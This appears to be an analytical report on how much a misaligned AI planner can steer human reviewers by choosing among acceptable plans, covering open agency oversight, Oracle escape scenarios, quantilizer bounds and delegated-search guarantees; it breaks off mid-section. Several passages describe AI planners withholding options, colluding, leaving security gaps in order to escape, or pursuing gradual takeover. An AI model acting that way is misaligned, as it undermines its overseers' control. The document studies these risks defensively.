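# Residual steering: how much it matters that an AI planner chooses among acceptable plans

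## The planner, the reviewer and the choice between approved plans

Residual steering is the influence an AI system has over people who reject the plans they find unacceptable but let it choose which acceptable plans they see. It is a topic in AI safety, which studies how people can use very capable AI systems without being harmed or losing control of them. A long-standing proposal in that field is to let the AI plan and have humans decide. Human approval helps block bad plans, but it does much less to limit the AI's choice among acceptable ones, and an AI system with its own goals could use that choice to advance them. People disagree on how much such a system could gain, partly because they mean different things by "acceptable".

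The *planner* is the AI system that searches for plans and decides which to propose. The *reviewer* is the person or group that approves or rejects the proposal. A *misaligned planner* pursues goals, sometimes ordinary ones, that its reviewer does not share. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which discusses the company's document on how its models should behave, mentions a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A planner that its maker had quietly tuned for revenue would count as misaligned.

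### The open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described an arrangement of this kind in detail and called it the open agency model. People supply the goals as prompts. Several generative models (systems that, like today's chatbots, produce varied outputs on request) draft plans, most of which go unused. Independent mechanisms compare and criticise the drafts and help with the selection. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within budgets and schedules, and monitors report the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler was arguing against a picture in which one AI system forms its own goals, keeps its plans to itself and carries them out, while humans try to control it from outside. He had large undertakings in mind, such as building a factory or developing a drug, and thought a single agent might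 work well for driving a car or playing a board game.

His later essays keep the scheme and state the human role more plainly. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, from January 2025, AI models compete to propose plans, humans choose among them with help from AI advisers, specialised agents carry out the chosen plan, and other systems oversee the work and report to humans. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* compares this with how human institutions take on big projects. Planning teams work out alternatives, decision-makers pick one, and operating units do their assigned parts. Institutions can send spacecraft to the Moon this way even though no single person understands everything involved.

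Drexler cautions that the model assigns roles without specifying what fills them, so an arbitrarily capable system could do the planning. This matters a good deal for steering, because a reviewer who needs the planner probably cannot list all the acceptable plans unaided, and so does not know what else the planner might have proposed.

Small versions of this arrangement already exist. The planner in *Plover* (2026), a system that operates graphical software for a user, writes and revises plans but does not directly control the environment where they run, and it may change only the steps still to come. In *Cocoa* (2024), an AI agent inside a document editor offers a few plans for a research question, and the user picks one and can then edit it. In the paper's example, a fictional researcher named Nora picks a plan because it begins with a list of detailed concepts she could use to tune the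 later searches. She makes a real choice, but only among the plans the agent chose to show her.

Drexler doubts that a planner in this position would have an agenda. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that training selects models for performing tasks, not for their own survival. But he does not rely on this to make the scheme safe. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* treats the AI components as actors that might collude to deceive people, and lists conditions under which collusion tends to fail: there are many actors, they have different histories and opposed objectives, they can communicate only through narrow channels, they make single rather than repeated decisions, and the collusion collapses unless all of them take part.

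These protections are not equally effective against steering. Critics look for poor or misleading proposals, so even a hostile critic can examine an acceptable plan closely and find nothing to report. Competition helps more, since a rival planner with different leanings may propose an acceptable plan that the misaligned planner would have withheld. But it helps only to the extent that the planners' leanings differ. Planners with similar training may favor the same plans without communicating, in which case auditors who check for collusion will find none.

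Drexler wrote in a separate comment that people need to be able to interpret proposals, and that understanding the processes behind them is less important. This is sensible for catching bad plans, but the priorities should be nearly reversed when the concern is steering, because nothing in an acceptable plan shows why the planner preferred it to the others.

### Ten plans for a power grid

Suppose a region asks a planner how to rebuild its power grid. Ten plans would pass review. Their costs are within two per cent of one another, and engineers expect about the same number of outages from each. The plans differ in who maintains the grid and how much it depends on AI systems. They are numbered from 1, the least dependent, to 10, the most. Under plan 1, the region's own crews do the repairs, and human operators balance supply and demand from a control room. Under plan 10, AI systems find the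 faults, schedule the repairs and balance the load, a single outside company maintains those systems, and the region closes its control room. The planner submits one of the ten plans, and the region approves it.

The ten plans form the *acceptable set* for this task. An *outright bad plan* is deceptive or harmful, and a fully informed reviewer would reject it. An example is a plan that leaves the substations open to flooding and hides this in an appendix. This plan is outside the acceptable set even if the region would have missed the appendix.

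A planner with no stake in the outcome could choose at random, giving every acceptable plan an equal chance. This *random choice* is the baseline for measuring steering. It would produce plan 10 one time in ten, while a misaligned planner whose goals are served by dependence on AI proposes plan 10 every time. The residual steering is the difference. Its size depends on how many acceptable plans there are, which can be measured in bits of choice, and on their spread, meaning how much they differ in what they give the planner.

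Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, suggested a similar comparison for an Oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. Someone who asks an Oracle which research project to fund has no good way to tell afterwards whether the advice was useful. Under their proposal, that person would fund both the Oracle's pick and a project drawn at random from the list, then reward the Oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. A region builds only one grid, so it can calculate how the chosen plan compares with a random one but cannot observe the difference.

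The example deliberately limits the reviewer by having the planner submit only one plan. If the region demanded three, it could choose among them, but the planner could still submit plans 8, 9 and 10.

### What "acceptable" means

This report has so far relied heavily on the word "acceptable" without explaining it much. The word can mean at least three things, and how dangerous steering looks depends a lot on which one a writer intends.

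On the loosest reading, a plan is acceptable if it passed review, which includes plans whose concealed harms the review missed. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* discusses this possibility. A siren world is a possible future that looks splendid to whoever inspects it but hides something terrible. The essay considers the argument that siren worlds should be rarer than good worlds, because they need both the bad things and a vast apparatus to conceal them. That rarity would make a random pick among the top contenders more likely to be good, but it doesn't stop a misaligned planner that is searching for a siren world. So if "acceptable" means only "approved", steering can be dangerous simply because review let a bad plan through.

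On the strictest reading, a plan is acceptable only if the reviewer would still approve it after taking into account its part in everything that comes later, including the next grid contract, the water system and the hospitals. Steering is then nearly harmless by definition, because any plan that contributes to a loss of control is unacceptable, and the planner can choose only among futures that the reviewer would accept as a whole. No actual reviewer could apply this standard, since what plan 10 contributes to depends on plans that nobody has proposed yet.

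A real question remains if the reviewer judges each plan alone but with full knowledge. From here on, an *acceptable plan* is therefore one the reviewer would approve, judging it on its own and knowing all its direct effects. An effect is direct if it follows from carrying out the plan, without any further decision by the planner or the reviewer. Under plan 10, the direct effects include the closing of the control room and the fact that, some years later, hardly anyone in the region knows how to run the grid by hand. They do not include what a planner later proposes to a region in that condition. This reviewer is idealised and misses nothing about the plan, so a plan that depends on undetected deception is not acceptable. Because the reviewer does not look beyond that plan, the definition leaves open what the combined effect of a hundred such approvals would be.

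Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how outputs that seem safe individually could be dangerous together. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe to read, which allows 32 different messages, and they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask two Oracles for 5 bits each and join the halves. Nobody has vetted the 1,024 combinations, though, and the Oracles might collude to produce a dangerous one. For the same reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that an Oracle of this type should maximize only the reward for its next answer, because one with longer-term aims might give a series of answers that are safe individually but dangerous together.

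*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), a paper on planning software for robots, argues that passing judgement on a plan is not enough, and proposes that the user compare the plan with an alternative and get an explanation of the difference. For the region, this would mean asking why the planner proposed plan 10 instead of plan 1, a question that a simple vote to approve or reject doesn't raise.

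### Deception, persuasion and omission

Residual steering is only one of several ways a planner can influence people. Another is deception, which means hiding or falsifying something that would change the reviewer's verdict. A plan that needs deception to win approval is by definition an outright bad plan, so a planner that submits one is no longer choosing among acceptable plans.

Persuasion tries to change the reviewer's opinion of the plans without changing the plans. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) includes an exchange in which OpenAI's o1-preview tries to talk a chooser into proposal A. The chooser rates A and C equally, puts both above B, and breaks the tie in favour of its initial preference, C. The model praises A for speeding up development and because it "reduces public trust issues", although by the chooser's own information A lowers public trust.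 It keeps arguing in its next two messages. If the model had controlled which proposals reached the chooser, it could have withheld C. The chooser would then have picked A over B without being told anything slanted. *Siren worlds* describes a case of persuasion without any talk. Its example is a world with no hidden evil, where every feature serves to seduce the inspector. This isn't steering either, because it distorts the reviewer's judgement.

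A planner can leave out a safeguard without having any goal in doing so. The pseudonymous essayist gwern gave a hypothetical example in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, a post about getting useful work from an untrustworthy Oracle. People ask the Oracle for a plan to cure cancer. Dozens of runs produce more or less the same long list of commands for rented computers, and inspectors find nothing suspicious in the plans or in the Oracle's internal workings. But the plan includes a database without a proper password, and within a day strangers have copied the Oracle and published it. The Oracle knows that beginners often make this mistake, but the mistake has no bearing on curing cancer. The post's author replied that this was ordinary security, which people can handle by keeping the Oracle's own computer off the internet, and that getting rid of a superintelligent adversary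 is extremely useful even if such gaps remain. gwern answered that even a neutral Oracle is dangerous by default.

That dispute is about a real risk, but the risk isn't steering. The plan was bad, because a reviewer who knew the password was missing would have refused it, and the planner did not care which plan anyone used. If a misaligned planner noticed the missing password and kept quiet in order to escape, its silence would be deception.

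In some borderline cases, the planner's influence can be classified only by asking what the reviewer would have done with the whole truth. Suppose the planner submits plan 10 with a summary that truthfully lists quicker repairs, the company's good record and steady running costs, but omits that the control room will close. If the region would have rejected the plan on learning of the closure, the summary is deceptive even though every sentence is true, and the plan is outright bad. If the region would have approved it anyway, the plan is acceptable and the planner's choice of it is residual steering, while the additional influence of the summary counts as persuasion.

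OpenAI uses "steering" differently, to include one-sided summaries. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* tells models to avoid steering users with an agenda, and Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that this covers selective emphasis and the omission of key perspectives, so a model asked about climate policy should give both the economic and the environmental arguments. A one-sided summary is easier to police than the choice of plan, because anyone who has the plan can check the summary against it, while checking the choice would require the other nine plans.

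A plan is harder to classify when its only fault is that it makes the region dependent on a particular company. Suppose plan 10 is cheap and reliable, and the planner describes it fully, but after ten years the region cannot do without the company that maintains its AI systems. If the region would refuse this dependence on learning of it, the plan is outright bad, however well the grid runs. If the region would accept it because the terms are good and only the grid is involved, the plan is acceptable, and the planner's preference for it is purely residual steering. The classification therefore depends on the reviewer's standards. If the region requires that its own staff be able to run the grid for a month unaided, plan 10 becomes unacceptable, perhaps along with plans 8 and 9, and the planner has fewer plans to choose from. A reviewer who would accept one such dependence but object to twenty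 is a difficult case, because each plan is acceptable on its own and the reviewer objects only to the collection.

### Two views of how much it matters

On one view, residual steering is negligible unless the acceptable set is vast. A reviewer with full knowledge has removed every plan that would do unacceptable harm by itself, so the planner chooses only among plans the reviewer accepts. If ten plans remain, the planner can't use that choice to carry out a scheme for seizing power, because no such scheme is among the ten. The worst outcome for the region is plan 10, which it would have approved knowing its consequences.

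The opposing view is that steering is enough for a misaligned planner to bring about a *gradual takeover*, in which humans lose control through many steps, each of which the reviewer approved. A useful planner is given many tasks. After the grid, it plans the water supply, then the hospitals, then perhaps the budget of the office that reviews its plans. Each time, it can propose the acceptable plan that makes people slightly more dependent and serves its own goals slightly better. It can do this without lying or giving critics anything to find, and the reviewer would not want to take back any single approval.

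Few writers put either view in these terms. The closest source for the view that steering is negligible is Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle, which must choose its answer from a list that people know or strongly suspect to be safe. In the extreme case it can answer only yes or no, and neither answer is likely to help it escape confinement. *Contest*, which announces a prize for good questions to put to an Oracle, says that a low-bandwidth Oracle has limited potential for manipulation because it has only a few possible answers.

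Escaping confinement is a much bigger goal than maintaining a grid, so an argument that an Oracle cannot escape with ten answers does not show that a planner cannot secure the grid's upkeep with ten plans. Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a warning that counts against applying their result to planners. They write that the worst questions for such an Oracle are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by giving it as the answer, because the Oracle is then determining the outcome more than describing it. A request for a plan is almost by design a question of that sort, since Plan 10 happens because the planner proposed it.

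*How to safely use an optimizer* defends a version of the same view for very large sets. Its author assumes that dangerous outputs are a tiny fraction of the outputs that satisfy the request. A randomly chosen hash function assigns each output to one of *m* bins, and the Oracle may use only the outputs in one particular bin, so each output survives with probability 1/*m*. If there are a trillion satisfactory outputs, a thousand of them dangerous, and a billion bins, about a thousand satisfactory outputs survive, and the chance that any dangerous output survives is at most one in a million. If *m* is as large as the number of satisfactory outputs, roughly one of them survives, and the method amounts to a random choice.

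A reply by gwern under the same post comes closest to the opposing view. In gwern's example, the Oracle makes a single binary choice between MongoDB and PostgreSQL, two respectable database programs that would both suit the plan. MongoDB has, by gwern's account, the worse history with default passwords, so the Oracle picks it every time and turns one choice into a near-certain escape. Another commenter objected that this choice was unusually important, and that an Oracle choosing between two randomly surviving outputs cannot control which feature of the plan they differ in. The post's author agreed, and added that measuring optimisation in bits is subtler than it first appears. A further comment came closer to a gradual version. An Oracle that may decline to answer controls one yes-or-no signal per query. The commenter asked whether a kilobyte of such signals, about eight thousand queries,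 could be enough to conquer the world, and answered "Maybe".

Both sides of this exchange, however, use the loosest reading of "acceptable". The satisfactory outputs in the post include the dangerous ones, and the reviewers in gwern's story would have rejected the plan if they had known the database would leak. The exchange is therefore mostly about bad plans that get accepted, and we can conclude little from it about plans that a fully informed reviewer would approve.

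Other works supply premises. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that highly intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have instrumental incentives to seek power over humans, which would give a misaligned planner a motive for preferring plan 10. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* includes the claim that most plans that might work for something hard, such as curing cancer, involve acquiring resources, mostly in ways unfriendly to human values. That claim is about all possible plans before review, and the plans that pass review may be quite different. Drexler's essays support the more relaxed view, because rival planners and bounded tasks would leave any one planner with less power to steer. But he argues that a well-designed organisation can get trustworthy results from untrusted components, and he focuses on how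 it exposes bad proposals and breaks up collusion. His essays do not address whether a planner gains anything that matters by choosing among good proposals.

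## How much a planner gains from one choice among acceptable plans

For a planner that chooses only once, the view that residual steering is negligible unless the acceptable set is vast holds only for features that very few acceptable plans have. When many acceptable plans have a feature, simple arithmetic shows that a few dozen plans will almost certainly include one that suits the planner.

### Bits of choice

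A planner that can choose among N acceptable plans has log₂ N *bits of choice*, so each doubling of the number of plans adds one bit. Two plans give it 1 bit, ten give it about 3.3, and a million give it about 19.9.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to express how strongly a mind or other process steers the world. He counts the possible outcomes that rank at least as high in the process's preferences as the one it achieved, and divides by the total number of outcomes to get the chance that a random draw would have done as well. The optimisation power in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal of that chance. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later post, gives the example of achieving the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance is one in four and the optimisation power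 is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A planner that proposes its single favourite of N plans exerts log₂ N bits in this sense. If five of ten plans would serve it equally well, and better than the other five, it exerts only 1 bit. Bits of choice are therefore the most it can exert by choosing.

The count depends on what people treat as a separate plan. *How to measure optimisation power* criticises the usual definition for leaving unclear what a random try is. For a planner, a random try is a uniform draw from the acceptable set, but someone still has to decide whether two plans that differ only in the colour of a fence count as one plan or two.

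A more serious limitation is that the measure uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky gives the example of a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it into the right position takes 1 bit. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the opposite case, an AI whose only goal is that the next toss of a certain coin will not come up heads. It can exert about 1 bit at most, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a structure around a star to power its search for proof that the coin is gone. The number of bits therefore doesn't show how much a choice matters or how much collateral damage it causes.

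### The N-times limit

A planner that chooses among N acceptable plans can make any feature at most N times as likely as random choice would, so n bits of choice can make it at most 2ⁿ times as likely. A feature is anything that a plan either has or lacks, such as a maintenance contract for a particular company. If K of the N plans have the feature, random choice produces it with probability K/N. A planner that wants the feature always proposes one of those K plans, so it gets the feature with probability 1, which is N/K times as likely. That ratio is largest when K is 1, and then it equals N. If K is zero, the planner cannot get the feature.

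The limit also holds when nobody knows in advance what the set contains. Suppose each of N plans has the feature with probability p. The chance that at least one has it is at most Np, because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their chances. A random choice has the feature with probability p, so the ratio is again at most N. The plans do not have to be independent, and the limit applies even to a superintelligent planner, which can still propose only what is in the set. But N has to include every acceptable plan the planner could have proposed, not just the drafts it showed to anyone.

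### Rare features and common ones

If 5 per cent of acceptable plans have the feature the planner is looking for, the probability that ten independent plans all lack it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The planner therefore finds it about 40 per cent of the time. With sixty plans, it finds the feature about 95 per cent of the time, and further plans add little. The table compares this with a feature that only one plan in a million has. The first row shows the results for a single plan, which is equivalent to choosing at random.

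| Independent acceptable plans | Bits of choice | Chance of getting a feature that 5% of plans have | Chance of getting a feature that one plan in a million has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 1 | 9.8% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 40% | 0.001% |
| 60 | 5.9 | 95% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | almost 100% | 63% |

The planner needs 14 plans to have an even chance of getting the common feature and about 693,000 to have the same chance of getting the rare one. The size of the set therefore matters a great deal for rare features but hardly at all for common ones.

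Review has already removed the features that would help a misaligned planner most, such as a hidden route to taking control. The remaining features it would want are mostly ordinary, such as a certain supplier or software platform, or somewhat more automation or data collection. Probably at least one acceptable plan in twenty has such features, though this is a guess. In the power-grid example, the planner's favourite was one plan in ten.

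Acceptable sets are also small less often than people in the debate suggest. The figures in the table assume independent plans, and ten drafts from one planner may be near copies that count for little more than one. But a planner can also search for useful variation on purpose. A plan with twenty open yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ versions, slightly over a million, and if all of them would pass review, the planner has 20 bits of choice. Any detailed plan for a large project probably has more than twenty such decisions. If steering were dangerous whenever the acceptable set was vast, it would be dangerous nearly everywhere. The better reason to doubt the danger is that most of those million versions hardly differ in anything that matters.

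Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth Oracle was an early proposal to limit the answer set, and it addresses a problem where the size of the set does matter. They assume an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle that wants to escape and could do so with at least one of its possible outputs. To allow more general answers than a vetted list would, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. Suppose the estimate is slightly too high, and one in a billion permitted messages would lead to escape. If people then pick 32 of the permitted messages at random for the Oracle to choose from, the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 32 in a billion.

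The same list is no protection against an Oracle that merely cares which answer people act on. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's examples, the Oracle is given a list of the companies on a stock exchange and names the one whose shares will do best over the coming week. With 500 companies on the list, a random answer names any given company 0.2 per cent of the time. An Oracle with a stake in one company would name it every time, which is 500 times as often and the most that the limit allows. Their own Oracle has no such stake, because they model it as caring only about its reward, which in this example depends on how the chosen company's shares perform. That assumption does not hold for a misaligned planner.

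### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor proved a limit of the same form in 2015 while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which researches AI risk. She was studying AI systems that score actions by a rule that leaves out something people care about. In her example, a system tasked with making money on the stock market may cause a crash because its scoring rule doesn't penalise crashes. The harder such a system searches for the highest score, the more likely it is to choose an action like this.

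Taylor's alternative to always choosing the best action is the *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution, which might give each action the probability that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top share q (the top tenth if q is 0.1), and draws one at random according to their base probabilities.

This works because discarding nine-tenths of the probability and scaling the rest back up to a total of 1 makes each remaining action ten times as likely as it was. Carey (2019) proves the general result in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*: a quantilizer takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Expected cost is the sum of each action's probability times its cost, so if no cost is negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is also at most 1/q times the base distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015)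 reports this bound as 10 times the base distribution's cost when q is 0.1 and 100 times when q is 0.01.

If q is 1/N, this is the N-times limit. A planner that picks its favourite from N independent draws proposes any given plan at most N times as often as the base distribution would, because the plan must first turn up among the draws. Carey's proof works for any ranking, so the bound covers both a quantilizer, which ranks actions by its user's scoring rule, and a misaligned planner, which ranks plans by its own goals. *How to safely use an optimizer* points out that choosing uniformly at random from all satisfactory outputs approximates a quantilizer whose top share is exactly the satisfactory set.

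LessWrong's index page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The bound applies only to a single decision, and according to MIRI's summary, ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The condition that no cost is negative also matters. Suppose half of all acceptable plans leave the reviewer a million dollars worse off in a way nobody priced, and the other half leave it a million better off. The average loss from choosing at random is then zero. A planner that prefers the harmful plans, and has two independent plans to choose from, can propose a harmful one three times out of four. The reviewer then loses half a million dollars on average, which is not a multiple of the zero loss from random choice. Carey proves more generally that if the effects omitted from the scoring rule can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad,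 any strategy other than copying the base distribution can do arbitrarily badly.

The reviewer doesn't always lose when the planner chooses by a different standard. In one of Carey's experiments, two people controlled a simulated hopping robot for 3,835 recorded runs. Carey ranked the runs by how far the robot leaned forward, although the real aim was to keep going and cover ground. A quantilizer that imitated the top 1 per cent of runs by lean did substantially better at the real aim than a system that imitated all the runs, while a system that learned to maximise lean fell over. In the other two environments, a driving task and a pinball game, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation. Similarly, a planner that always favours a certain supplier may benefit the reviewer if the supplier is good.

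### When the gain is a matter of degree

Most of what a planner could gain from an acceptable plan is a quantity, such as the amount of money that goes to a supplier or the number of decisions that pass to AI systems. The natural measure of such a gain is the difference between the best available plan for the planner and the average one, since choosing at random would yield the average plan's amount on average.

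Suppose the gains are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of 10 independent plans is then worth 1.54σ more than the average, the best of 1,000 is worth 3.24σ more, and the best of a million is worth 4.86σ more. A million plans is 100,000 times as many as ten, but the gain is only roughly three times as large. Tripling σ would increase the gain by about as much with just ten plans.

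Suppose the acceptable plans for a building project pay a favoured supplier 10 million dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 50,000. A planner choosing among ten plans can get the supplier about 77,000 dollars extra, and one choosing among a million can get about 243,000. If the standard deviation is 500,000, ten plans yield about 770,000 extra. A reviewer who wants to limit steering on this project would therefore do better to narrow the range of payments than to cut the number of plans, even from a million to ten.

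These figures assume that the planner knows exactly what each plan will give it. If its forecasts are imperfect, the gain is multiplied by their correlation with the true values, assuming the forecasts are also normally distributed. At a correlation of 0.5, the best-looking of ten plans is worth 0.77σ.

The normal distribution is the more doubtful assumption, because it makes extreme gains very rare. If plans worth twice as much to the planner are instead a quarter as common, at every level of gain, the gain from the best of N plans grows roughly with the square root of N. The best of a million plans is then worth about 300 times the best of ten. If gains are instead spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the best of ten plans is on average 91 per cent of the way up, and having a million plans could add only the remaining 9 per cent.

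When the planner's gain means a loss for the reviewer, the reviewer refuses the plans that would give the planner the most, so review tends to put a ceiling on what the planner can gain by choosing among acceptable plans. Review doesn't limit gains in this way when the reviewer loses nothing it notices or minds. If very large gains of that kind exist, the planner could gain a lot by choosing from a vast acceptable set.

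### How much one bit can do

These limits help in judging a dispute in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, which Simon Fischer posted in March 2024. Fischer assumes that few satisfactory outputs are dangerous. He argues that an output is dangerous only if something selected it to serve a goal other than the user's, and that outputs that serve a goal as demanding as taking over the world must be extremely rare. He restricts this claim to modest requests, since an AI that had to produce 10³⁰ paperclips would cause a disaster in any case. One commenter doubted that the assumption could hold for the most ambitious tasks people might set, because most of these involve technology that could itself take over the world.

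gwern's database example, in which one binary choice between two respectable components makes a leak nearly certain, drew the reply that this was an important bit and not a random one. By the N-times limit, one bit can at most double the probability of anything. If one satisfactory output in a billion is dangerous, an Oracle with one bit raises the risk to two in a billion, and Fischer is right that nobody would notice. If half of the satisfactory plans use the component that leaks, one bit can take the risk from 50 per cent to 100 per cent, and gwern is right that this is a disaster. Both cases are doublings. The two sides disagree about how common the danger is among plans that people would accept, and counting bits can't settle that.

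Under this limit, one bit can add at most 50 percentage points to the risk, and only when random choice already produces the bad result half the time. It adds at most 1 point if random choice produces the bad result 1 per cent of the time, and at most 10 points if random choice does so 90 per cent of the time. The 90 per cent case is awkward for gwern's wider argument that insecurity is the normal condition of computer systems and that there are vastly more ways to be insecure than secure. If that is true, a randomly chosen plan would probably leak as well. The danger would be real, but little of it would come from the Oracle's choice, and better security would help more than a smaller set of plans. Another commenter suggested that even one bit of malicious superhuman optimisation could substantially increase the chance of doom. It could do so only if a random choice between the same options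 already carried a substantial chance of doom.

The reply about important bits is correct in the setting Fischer had in mind. Suppose the Oracle can choose between two plans drawn at random. They may differ in a thousand places and still use the same component. If half of all plans use the component that leaks and the rest use a sound one, both plans will use the sound one a quarter of the time, so the Oracle can get its leak only 75 per cent of the time.

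To guarantee a leak, the Oracle must be able to change the component in whatever plan it has. One bit of choice can be enough for this, although the commenter objected that it would take far more. The amount depends on what else the Oracle could have changed. If it could alter any one of a thousand two-way decisions, or none, it had 1,001 plans to choose from, which is about 10 bits of choice. If it could change only the component, it had two plans, which is 1 bit, and it could still guarantee the leak.

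A similar case among acceptable plans is a choice between two sound suppliers for a ten-year contract. The planner has only one bit of choice, but that bit decides which supplier gets the contract. How serious this is depends on the spread, which here is how different the next ten years would be under the two suppliers.

### How little a reviewer expresses by choosing

If the planner submits several plans and the reviewer picks one, the reviewer's influence can also be measured in bits. A commenter on Drexler's open agency model used this measure to argue that generating many proposals and selecting among them provides little of the scheme's value. A proposal for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes of information. Evaluating proposals takes people time, so four billion is a generous upper limit on how many they could read, and picking one of those would express only 32 bits of preference,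 or 4 bytes. The commenter suggested that people instead compare two approaches at a time and have the AI revise its work after each comparison. After seeing four billion approaches, they would have supplied two billion bits.

The arithmetic is right, and with realistic numbers the reviewer's influence is even smaller. A reviewer who picks one of three plans expresses 1.6 bits, and one who can only approve or reject a single plan expresses at most 1 bit. A two-kilobyte proposal contains about 16,000 bits, so the reviewer's choice determines almost none of the text.

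But most of those 16,000 bits may not need the reviewer's attention. The task fixes many of them, since a pump has to fit its pipe whoever writes the plan. The request fixes others, and a two-page brief can hold as much information as a short proposal. Many of the rest are wording and layout, which benefit nobody. A reviewer loses nothing by leaving the order of the paragraphs to the planner, for example. Yudkowsky makes a related point about optimisation in general, that people can put the things they care about in order only by leaving disorder in things they don't, such as the waste heat from their brains.

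The argument is strong when the planner can settle many small details in its own favour. Imagine a 10-million-dollar project with 1,000 minor decisions, each with two equally acceptable options, one of which pays the planner's favoured supplier 100 dollars more than the other. Random choices give the supplier an average of 50,000 dollars from these details, with a standard deviation of about 1,600. A planner that always picks the option that pays the supplier more gives it 100,000. The extra 50,000 is only half a per cent of the budget, but it puts the total nearly 32 standard deviations above the average, far beyond the best of a million random plans, because the planner is choosing among 2¹⁰⁰⁰ plans.

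Choosing among random versions would be a poor defence here. A reviewer who read four billion of them and picked the one that paid the supplier least would get a payment only about 10,000 dollars below the average. Adding one line to the request to cap the supplier's extra payments at 20,000 dollars would reduce the payment by three times as much.

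## What a reviewer's minimum standard guarantees against a planner with other goals

A spending cap limits steering because the reviewer sets it before seeing any plan, and the planner must then choose a plan that meets it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out how much a reviewer can guarantee with such a standard when the planner has other goals. Their results are the best formal support for the view that the reviewer loses only a limited amount to steering.

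### Delegated search

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) studies a principal who leaves a search to an agent. In one example, companies work out several ways to structure a merger, and the regulator who has to rule on it sees only the one they propose. The principal corresponds to the reviewer and the agent to the planner.

In the paper's main model, the planner draws n candidate plans at random from a pool. Each candidate has a nonnegative value x to the reviewer and a nonnegative value y to the planner. The planner proposes one candidate, and the reviewer learns its x and approves or rejects it without seeing the other n − 1. If the reviewer rejects it, both sides get zero. The benchmark is the reviewer's average payoff from seeing all n candidates and choosing the one with the highest x.

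A *threshold rule* approves any plan whose x reaches a fixed minimum. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that for every pool there is a minimum that guarantees at least half the benchmark. The reviewer doesn't need to know y, and the planner can have any goal, as long as it prefers an approved plan to no plan.

The proof sets the minimum, θ, so that the best candidate reaches it half the time. Whenever any candidate passes, the planner proposes one that does, so half the time the reviewer gets at least θ. The planner's goals matter only when two or more candidates pass. When only one passes, the planner has to propose it, and the reviewer also gets the full amount by which it exceeds θ. For any given candidate, the chance that all the others fall short is at least one half, so the reviewer gets at least half of each candidate's expected excess. The benchmark is at most θ plus the sum of these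 expected excesses, so the reviewer gets at least half the benchmark on average.

This argument comes from the study of *prophet inequalities*, which compare a gambler with a prophet. The gambler sees numbers one at a time and must take the current one or give it up for good. The prophet knows all the numbers in advance and takes the largest. Samuel-Cahn showed in 1984 that a gambler who takes the first number above a suitable threshold averages at least half of what the prophet gets. In delegated search, the candidates can be lined up in the order the planner prefers them, favourite first. The planner then proposes the first one that meets the reviewer's minimum, which is the one a gambler using that minimum as a threshold would take. Since the gambler's guarantee holds for any order, the reviewer has the same guarantee whatever the planner prefers.

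No rule can guarantee, for every pool, more than half of what a reviewer would average by seeing all the candidates and choosing the best. Suppose that nearly all candidates are worth 1 to the reviewer, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the search also finds a plan worth 100, which the planner likes least. A reviewer who could see all the candidates would average about 2. A reviewer who accepts ordinary plans gets 1, because the planner never proposes the rare plan. A reviewer who accepts only the rare plan gets 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, which also averages 1.

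Steering does this much harm only because the planner dislikes the plan the reviewer would most want. If x and y are independent and vary continuously, the reviewer keeps at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the benchmark. If it can also observe y and there are many candidates, it can raise the guarantee to about 74.5 per cent by setting a higher minimum for plans the planner likes more. Few reviewers could measure an AI planner's preferences, but they could apply the principle roughly, for instance by setting a higher minimum for a plan that gives the planner's maker a long contract.

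Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that the reviewer in this model loses nothing by voting on a single proposal. Any more elaborate exchange with the same planner, such as asking for three plans and picking one, is equivalent to having the planner submit one plan and applying a suitable approval rule.

They prove a similar result for when both sides already know the options and are unsure only which are feasible. A region might know ten standard grid designs and ask the planner which would work on its terrain. Checking a design costs money, and a misaligned planner could leave the designs it dislikes unchecked. The reviewer can still secure half of what its own best search would give after paying for the checks, but its minimum must account for each option's checking cost and its chance of being feasible. If the planner has time to check only some of the options, the guarantee falls to about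 32 per cent.

### Ten candidate plans

A reviewer who knows the pool can often do much better than half. Suppose the planner draws ten candidates whose values to the reviewer are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of the ten is worth on average 10/11, or about 0.909.

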